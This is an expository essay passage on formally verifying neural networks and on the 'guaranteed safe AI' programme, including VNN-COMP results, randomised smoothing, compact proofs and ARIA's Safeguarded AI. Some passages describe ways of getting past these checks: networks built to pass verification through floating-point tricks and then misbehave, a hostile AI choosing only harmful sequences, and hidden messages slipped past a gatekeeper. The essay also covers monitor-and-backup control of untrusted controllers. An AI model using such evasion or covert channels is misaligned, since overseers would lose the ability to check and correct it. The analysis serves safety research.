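We can find the exact minimum by considering the two ways the second unit can behave. If x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> is negative, h<sub>2</sub> is 0 and y is x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>. Otherwise y is 2x<sub>2</sub>. Neither can be negative, so the true minimum is 0. Given enough time, this kind of case analysis settles any such question about a ReLU network, but each unit whose input could be either negative or positive may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce about 10<sup>90</sup> cases.

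### From collision avoidance to photographs

The standard early test was ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One version consists of 45 neural networks, each with five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs. Each output is a score for one piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. One property requires that the network does not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

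There are ten such properties. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

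VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. α,β-CROWN won in 2025. It uses graphics processors to combine formula-based bounds with splitting, much as in the example above. The table shows how many problems it settled on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Time limit per problem | Settled by the winner |
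|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Classifying sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| Photographs, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |

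The photograph benchmarks are harder than a random selection would be, because the people who proposed them removed problems that a basic method could solve. Even so, the winner settled a smaller share of problems for the transformers, which had only two or three layers, than for networks with fifty times as many parameters. Transformers are the type of network that language models use.

Size alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters, and the winner settled all 18 problems set for it. Some of these problems allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's internal quantities almost fixed. Another benchmark covers only tiny movements of a robot's camera, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

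Theorems that cover a whole range of operation exist for much smaller systems. One benchmark contains neural safety certificates for control systems with two to six dimensions. Each certificate must meet its conditions at every state within fixed limits. The winning entry proved that the conditions held in six of the 12 problems and found counterexamples in the other six.

The seventh competition took place in Lisbon in 2026. The organisers again ran every tool themselves on standard hardware, with settings from the tools' developers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

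### A certificate made from random noise

Some tools in the 2025 competition relied on sampling. SobolBox tries many well-spaced inputs, searches near the most extreme results, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. On the sentence benchmark, it reported this for 795 of the 1,080 problems. The winner proved that the property held in only 433 and found counterexamples to the rest. For larger networks, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On the photographs with 100 categories, it reported that 190 of the 200 properties held, although the winner found counterexamples to 29.

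Randomised smoothing replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with the original classifier, and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each number in the image is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

Suppose that the original classifier answers "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. If someone alters the image slightly, the noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so the share of "cat" answers can't fall very far. In the worst case it falls to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − d/σ). Here d is the size of the alteration (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as

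d < σ × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

So the smoothed classifier still outputs "cat" for every alteration smaller than this, including any that an adversary chooses. That part is an ordinary theorem that holds for any classifier, because the proof doesn't depend on the network's internals.

Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. Suppose we draw 1,000 noisy copies and the classifier answers "cat" every time. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, we can then be 99.9% confident, rather than the usual 95%, that p is at least 1 − 6.9/1,000, or about 0.993. If each number in the image runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, the certified distance is about 0.62. For an image with 3,072 numbers, this allows every number to change by almost three brightness levels at once. With 100,000 copies, all classified as "cat", the distance would rise only to about 0.95.

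Only the noise is random here, and the testers generate it themselves, so they know that the samples are independent and come from the right distribution. Testers of a system in use can rarely establish this. The 99.9% is the chance that the draw of noise was not misleadingly favourable. It isn't the share of alterations that the classifier withstands, because a correct certificate covers all of them.

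Someone who certifies a million images in this way should allow for about a thousand wrong certificates, and an attacker who could identify those images would target them. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs to classify one image and must work under heavy noise. Classification, like certification, uses a sample to estimate the most common answer, which adds another small chance of error.

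### When the computer rounds the numbers

Proofs about networks usually assume exact arithmetic. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1.

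*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding errors in a verifier's arithmetic can make its claims false. It describes images constructed to exploit these errors for robust networks trained to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. CROWN, an earlier method on which the 2025 winner builds, has the same weakness if an attacker can also alter the network. The paper concludes that a verifier offers no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or allows for the worst possible rounding error.

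A verifier that rounds carefully can still be wrong about what a network will output in use. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish between bounding a network's output under exact arithmetic and bounding its output on the machine that runs it. For the sum above, a verifier could correctly prove that the exact answer is 1 while the machine computes 0. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the environment they run in, including the order and precision of operations, and behave differently depending on what they detect. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable to such networks.

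Nobody is likely to train such a network by accident. For an ordinary network, rounding probably matters only when the proof succeeds by a tiny margin. Such cases do occur. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they published a second set of scores that allowed a tolerance of one in a million. The danger is greater if the network comes from someone who wants it to pass verification and then misbehave, because they can use rounding errors to hide the misbehaviour. The 2020 paper suggests, as one remedy, using networks whose quantities all take a limited set of exact values, so that their arithmetic has no floating-point errors.

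Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof was probably a mistake. Two tools claimed proofs, one for 12 problems and the other for 18. The competition's organisers would like to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that others can check.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

The theorems so far concern small changes to an input. Jason Gross and his collaborators have tried to prove how often a network is right across all its inputs, and to shorten the proof by understanding how the network works. Their main example is a one-layer transformer trained to find the largest of several numbers. *Compact Proofs* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of four numbers.

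The simplest proof runs the network on every possible sequence and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, 99.73%. With 64 possible numbers, for example, this would take 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 17 million, runs. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the computation needed to check it. A proof that uses no understanding of the network can be shortened by running only some of the sequences and counting the rest as failures, but running half would then prove an accuracy of only about 50%.

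The network uses a mechanism called attention, which gives each number in the sequence a weight and mixes information from the numbers in proportion to their weights. The network gives larger numbers more weight, so the output is mostly a copy of the largest one.

This makes a shorter proof possible. If the largest number is 50 and the network answers correctly even when the other numbers all distract it badly, it should also answer correctly when they distract it less. Gross and colleagues turn this into a valid argument by accounting for the order of the numbers and the special role of the last one. The proof has to consider only the combinations of the largest number, the last number and one distracting number. With 64 possible numbers, there are 64<sup>3</sup>, or about 262,000, combinations.

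Still shorter proofs bound the parts of the mechanism separately. They bound the most attention that a wrong number could receive and the most harm that attention to a wrong number could do, then assume that both happen together. The same simplification made the interval bounds loose. The resulting proofs take less computation to check but guarantee a lower accuracy, although it is still higher than the accuracy guaranteed by proofs of the same length that use no understanding of the mechanism.

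Gross and colleagues first prove that their calculation gives a valid bound for any network of this type, so a mistaken explanation of the network can make the bound too low to be useful but can't make the theorem false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test explanations of how networks work, since a good explanation should make the bound tighter and the proof shorter. Gross and colleagues have also applied the method to networks trained on modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face), and used it to compare rival explanations of networks that learned the algebra of groups.

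Proof and understanding seemed to be competing explanations for the reliability of verified software. Here understanding is what makes the proof affordable.

### Why the proofs don't scale

A trained network contains a lot of apparent noise besides the method that researchers have understood. Each piece of noise may do little harm, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, and the ways of bounding it that take little computation are very loose. In one part of the proof, Gross and colleagues needed to bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row of a product of four matrices (tables of numbers).

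| How they bounded the difference | Result |
|---|---|
| Calculating it exactly | 1.8 |
| Doubling the largest entry, ignoring its sign | 2.0 |
| Multiplying only some of the matrices together first | 5.7 |
| Bounding the effect of each matrix in turn | 97 |

The bound that takes the least computation is more than fifty times too large, even in a network with one layer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) identifies the accumulation of such errors as a key obstacle. Proof length also tends to grow exponentially with the number of layers. The network in the paper lacked some standard components of language models, and the researchers couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much.

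Gross and colleagues suggest removing the noise through training, or estimating its effect by sampling or by heuristic arguments that describe typical cases. Sampling would probably work on much larger networks, but it would give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a worst-case one. They also hope that AI systems will write the proofs. That would save human labour, but proofs that are too long to check would stay too long unless the AI found simpler descriptions of the network, which may not exist.

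### A $1,000 prize for one pixel

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had been halfway through a PhD on software testing and verification before he joined Anthropic, thought proofs about large networks were hopeless. In a public online discussion, he offered $1,000 for a proof about a far easier case. The network had to be an EfficientNet, a standard type of image classifier, and classify at least 99% of a set of handwritten digits correctly. The problem was to find the largest possible change in the probability it assigns to any digit when the least significant bit of one pixel changes, for example from brightness 200 to 201.

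Entrants had until the end of 2022 and could train their own network or set its parameters by hand. The proof could not involve running the network or any equivalent computation. Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet that nobody would produce such a proof by 2025, or even a loosely equivalent one for a GPT-3-class model by 2040, which he called "a very bold claim".

One reader thought that a bound was easy to find, because each layer can magnify a change only by a certain factor and these factors can be multiplied together. But the product may be enormous. If each of 20 layers could triple a change, the bound for a change of 1/255 would be about 14 million, though a probability can't change by more than 1. Hatfield-Dodds offered half the prize for a nontrivial bound and insisted that it apply to floating-point arithmetic.

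Another reader proposed exploiting rounding. The first layer would multiply each pixel, scaled to between 0 and 1, by the smallest positive number that the computer can represent. The result rounds to 0 if the brightness is 127 or less, and to that smallest number otherwise. A later step scales that number up to 1, so the rest of the network receives a black-and-white image. Changing the least significant bit can turn 126 into 127 or 128 into 129, but never 127 into 128, so the largest possible change in any probability is exactly zero.

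Hatfield-Dodds accepted the assumptions and said he would be happy to pay if it worked. He also pointed out that it was very different from any safety proof we care about. The reader still had to train the network and show that it could reach 99% accuracy, and planned to send him the code.

A third participant objected that Hatfield-Dodds was attacking a strawman, because researchers would build a theory from general assumptions about the world and about people rather than prove theorems about particular sets of images. The participant added that they would probably also design networks that are easier to prove things about. Hatfield-Dodds apologised for seeming to dismiss all uses of proof, and agreed that formal specifications were valuable. He still thought safety proofs about simplified systems couldn't give reliable guarantees about large models, partly because realistic assumptions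 about people are hard to formalise.

Both of the earlier dates have now passed, and 2040 is 14 years away. The VNN-COMP results don't meet his challenge, because their theorems about images cover small changes to particular images and his question covers every possible image. He also said, after a quick look at a published bounding method, that it seemed to break the rule against running the network, and the competition's tools might break it too. That rule is stricter than safety requires, because a proof that uses a lot of computation is just as valid. Even without the rule, his claim about GPT-3 would still seem fairly likely to hold for a network trained in the ordinary way. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16, and compact proofs have so far worked for networks with very few layers.

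The claim looks weaker if people can design the network to suit the proof. The rounding trick would work for a classifier of any size, because the proof concerns only the first layer. If a program converts all text to lower case before a language model reads it, it is easy to prove that capital letters never affect the answer, however large the model is. Such proofs can establish that a system ignores something. To prove that its answers are harmless, one would also need a formal definition of harm.

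## Could proofs cover an AI system's effects on the world?

Proving that a chatbot's answers are harmless would require a formal description of what people might do with them and a definition of harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out a general form for such theorems. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a numerical safety guarantee built from three components.

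- The world model takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe.
- The specification gives a score between 0 and 1 to the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions in the light of its past observations and actions. The score depends on the world model. It could be, for example, the probability that nobody gets hurt.
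- The verifier calculates the score or finds limits on it. The system qualifies if every score within those limits is one that people have agreed to accept.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier can check each action the system proposes, much as the proof checker did for the agent with two registers. Nobody has to prove anything about the network's weights.

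### A machine that makes DNA

One example in the paper is an AI system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may synthesise. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those that would benefit people's health. The world model relates the structure of molecules to disease. For each sequence, the verifier checks that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit.

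To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the laboratory makes at most 1,000 sequences a year, and that the public will tolerate a 1% chance that any of them causes harm. The score is the probability of a year without harm, so it has to be at least 0.99. The policy is to make a sequence only if the world model puts its risk at 1 in 100,000 or less. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

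P(harm during the year) ≤ 1,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.01

The score therefore lies between 0.99 and 1, and the policy qualifies. (A policy of making nothing would score 1, which is why the specification also requires the system to accept useful sequences.)

This is a probabilistic guarantee and, like the valve engineer's, it holds only relative to the world model.

### Several probabilities instead of one

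Suppose biologists have two theories about how a certain kind of protein gets into human cells. They are 99% sure of theory A, and theory B is the only alternative. The table gives the risk from two sequences under each theory.

| | Risk if A is right | Risk if B is right | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Sequence 2 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

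A verifier that uses the average would accept both sequences. If the world model returns both distributions as a set, a sequence must stay within the limit under each of them, so the verifier accepts only the second. This stricter test matters if B is right, because a thousand sequences like the first would then have about a 39% chance of causing harm, assuming that their risks are independent.

The average also depends on the 99% figure, for which there may be little evidence, while the set needs no such figure. The set also gives some protection against a hostile AI, because an AI that has worked out which theory is right can't use that knowledge to exceed the limit. But if the AI can also tell which particular sequences will be harmful, it can propose only those, as the hostile suggester did with the coin.

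Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The world model can list the ways a person might behave instead of predicting what they will do, and the theorem then has to hold for each. The valve engineer did this when she allowed her operator to make any of five requests every second, without assigning probabilities to them.

However, the verifier can approve fewer actions when the list of possibilities is longer. If the engineer's model allowed the operator to drill a hole in the tank, the engineer could not prove any controller safe.

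### Can a proof make something impossible?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, had made stronger claims in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and that proofs are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple and colleagues describe Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for "provably compliant systems", which starts with simple sensors, memory devices and processors. Each would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then combine these parts into larger systems and combine the proofs as well. The products might include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, or AI hardware that works only in one place or for a limited time.

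A proof shows only that something is impossible in a model, and an intelligent adversary will look for ways the real machine differs from that model. Omohundro accepts that the proof depends on a description of the attacker. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a January 2025 post by Nora Ammann, another of the 17 authors, he explained that proofs about software are enough if an adversary can attack only through the intended digital channels. Physical attacks require a model of the device and a proof that covers a stated class of attackers. The machine is then provably secure against that class, but someone still has to judge whether the real attacker belongs to it.

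Omohundro also claimed that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI systems will find and exploit every weakness. This is plausible for software under attack, where people have found many bugs. But a proof doesn't necessarily remove every weakness.

A related argument, that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property a system really has, is wrong. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every interpretation of the axioms. Consider a controller that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and opens both valves only if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the controller is safe, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that the controller is safe. Stronger axioms would solve the problem in this case, and ordinary controllers are unlikely to cause it.

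### Is the world too complicated to model?

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing or what would happen if a transistor failed. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

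He was especially sceptical about proofs involving DNA. He argued that predicting how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann replied that a safety guarantee doesn't need such a precise prediction. The world model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that can really happen and perhaps some things that can't. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus into a cell. This requires modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius rather than a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann admitted that even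 this is too hard at present.

This answers Dickson's argument about simulating bodies, but the check would cover fewer kinds of harm than the specification in the example. A toxin can harm people without any virus entering a cell, and a virus might attack crops. Each further kind of harm would need its own model and proof.

Omohundro explained that he and Tegmark had intended a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove only that the synthesiser makes nothing else. This is far more feasible than proving that sequences are safe, because the theorem concerns a computer, a mechanism and a list rather than biology. The board's judgement that the listed sequences are safe would be unproven, and it would also have to consider what someone could assemble from several permitted pieces.

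Dickson also argued that nobody could measure the world in enough detail to supply such models with data. After years of work, researchers at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the mapping produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Ammann again pointed out that bounds require less information than exact predictions. One can know that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without knowing exactly what it will be.

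Another of Ammann's examples is less reassuring. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to learn to beat most people, but nobody had proved how far it could differ from a real bat, so it could not support a guarantee about the robot's behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general reply to doubts about world models. They argue that an AI system able to seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs only one working plan, which it can adjust along the way, while a safety theorem has to rule out every harmful plan. The AI's own model might also be hidden in a network that nobody can inspect.

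They are more convincing when they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They also suggest that a world model may be easier to understand than the AI that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### Safe until when?

Dickson expected guarantees about the physical world to cover short periods at best. A calculation by Dalrymple and colleagues shows why. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in the real world for n steps with probability at least

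(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

If each step takes one second and ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 99% after 100 seconds, 70% after an hour and less than 0.02% after a day. These bounds are pessimistic, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to a failure, but the theorem doesn't establish higher ones.

One response is to let the AI system act for only a short time and renew that permission only after a new proof. Ammann describes another, which pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple backup. The verifier checks only that the backup could still rescue the system.

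Suppose the engineer's tank holds 1,000 litres and its inlets add at most 10 litres a second. The backup shuts the valves, but up to 30 litres more can flow in before they close, so it can prevent a flood from any level up to 970 litres. Every second, a monitor calculates the highest level the tank could reach in the next two seconds, and hands control to the backup if that level is above 970 litres. Each check covers only the next two seconds, but the tank never overflows, whatever the untrusted controller does. The theorem still assumes that the backup, the valves and the level sensor work.

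The method needs a safe state that the system can return to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a self-driving car can't just switch off its controller on a motorway, so its backup must be able to bring it to a stop. It is hard to see what the backup would be for an AI system that negotiates contracts or publishes articles, because people can't be made to forget what they have read.

The developers could also monitor whether the world behaves as the model predicts. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had offered the $1,000 prize for a proof about one pixel, commented on Ammann's post that this was an excellent idea but would be pointless if one had a real guarantee. Monitoring is useful because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. But the need for it shows that such a guarantee is much weaker than the word suggests.

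### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a formal definition of harm. Each possible outcome gets a value from 0 to 1, and each situation has a default value, which is what one could normally expect. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some other action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an AI system in a hospital can treat an infection with either of two drugs. It chooses one that cures the patient but leaves her deaf, an outcome with a value of 0.5. The other drug would have led to a full recovery, with a value of 0.9. If the default is 0.8, the system has harmed her. If the default is 0.4, perhaps because most patients with this infection die, it hasn't, even though its choice and the result are the same. So someone has to choose the defaults as well as the values for every situation the system might face. The paper calls the definition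 a starting point and describes using it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Dickson's example was misinformation. A chatbot's reply might end up in a private email or a political speech, and a genuine photograph can mislead people out of context. Ammann conceded the point about chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. The approach suits tasks such as managing an electricity grid or a supply chain, where people understand the science and can list the states the system must avoid. For example, a rule that a tank must never hold more than 1,000 litres doesn't require a general definition of harm.

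Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates describe closed, well-understood tasks when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but talk about current and near-future AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He also called the programme "vaporware", a product that is announced but never delivered. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects had only just received funding. Hatfield-Dodds's complaint about scope is stronger than the vaporware charge. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of tasks, and that secure infrastructure would limit the damage done by AI systems that have no guarantee.

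Even when a task has a formal specification, a general agent can send a hidden message past the gatekeeper by choosing among several correct solutions. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. A commenter added that people would have to limit how often they used the system, since 1,000 uses could still convey 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text. The time or energy the AI spent on each answer might reveal more. Most useful work has more than one acceptable answer, so Ammann would sometimes settle for a limit on how much information the choice could carry.

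### Guarantees or estimates?

Dickson complained that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, rejected this because the specification may itself involve probabilities of harm. He is right about Dalrymple and colleagues, but the complaint fits Tegmark and Omohundro's talk of impossibility better.

Still, the framework defines a guarantee broadly. The definition includes a proof that failure is impossible in the model and a proved upper limit on its probability, but also an estimate that would become correct if the computation ran for ever. Like a logical inductor, such an estimate may be badly wrong at any given time. Ammann agrees that one can't trust a particular figure from it, since the computation may not yet have found an important possibility. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and require at least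 level 8 for a strong guarantee, which excludes methods that are correct only in the limit. It would be clearer to call the results of those methods estimates.

An estimate from a good model can be very valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, whereas fewer than 0.4% of bridges now collapse per decade. They attribute the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering. This is good evidence that mathematical models are useful, but Dickson notes that structural engineers use them to produce estimates, not guarantees.

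He also asked how anyone could know that a proof about a DNA synthesiser describes the machine in front of them, which might have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Ammann proposed combining tamper-resistant hardware with cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. These could show that nobody has swapped the software since the proof, but not that the manufacturer built the circuits as the proof assumes, so someone still has to inspect the factory or trust it.

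### ARIA changes course

The British agency ARIA funds the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, a programme called *Safeguarded AI* with a budget of £59 million, according to its web page. The programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. Its original aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper that checks proofs.

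In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought commercial developers would soon supply most of the abilities the programme needed. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went to software tools for building models and proofs.

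ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan had assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, and ARIA decided that this was false. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems whose owners use it. If attackers can run a capable model without one, strengthening their targets makes more sense. Ammann, who had by then taken over from Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

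The programme now supports eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include software for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Existing projects on physical systems continue. One is on the supply of medicines, and its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry.

The change moves most of the new money to the area where Dickson expected proofs to work best. A program's specification and surroundings are easier to formalise than a power grid's, let alone a society's. ARIA did not say that modelling the physical world had proved too difficult, and it still hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices.

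### What cheaper proofs can and can't fix

Both sides expected AI to make proofs easier to produce. In January 2025 Ammann reported that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a standard collection of mathematical problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI agents have since done most of the proving for lean-zip, and Category Labs estimated that they could cut the work on its own proof from four person-weeks to less than one. Both projects involved a single program of moderate size. According to Ammann, the effort of proving has historically grown quickly with the size of a system, and one of the programme's main bets is that AI will change this. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, which presents ARIA's cybersecurity funding, treats it as an open question whether AI can prove critical industrial software secure at a useful scale and speed.

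Dickson objected that modelling and specification are harder than proving, and that AI might help with them only once it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expects AI assistants to help sooner, by suggesting parts of a model and looking for mistakes in it, but agrees that when proving is done at scale, the specifications and assumptions become the main things people have to trust.

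Suppose a team spends 4 person-weeks on the specification and world model and 16 on the proof. If AI takes over the proof entirely, the team's work falls from 20 person-weeks to 4, but the chance that the specification is wrong stays the same. If the team then uses the original 20 person-weeks to verify five systems, with the same care over each, it should expect five times as many wrong specifications. It could instead spend the 16 person-weeks it saved on checking what the theorem means.

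Producing proofs faster can help with this checking. Engineers are reluctant to change a specification after spending months on a proof, but if the proof takes an hour, they can correct the specification and prove the theorem again the same day. They can also use a more detailed world model, such as one in which valves stick or operations take time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise specifications and to find cases in which two candidate specifications disagree.

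Letting AI write the whole world model would save still more work, but Ammann opposes this because the AI might make mistakes or deliberately mislead people. Ammann instead wants human experts to write the models with help from narrow AI systems, in a form that other people can audit.

A search for awkward cases can also find only failures that the model can represent. The engineer's first world model described whether each valve was open or shut, but not how much liquid was in the tank, so no search through it could have found the flood. Someone, or some AI system, had to know that tanks can overflow and add the liquid level to the model.
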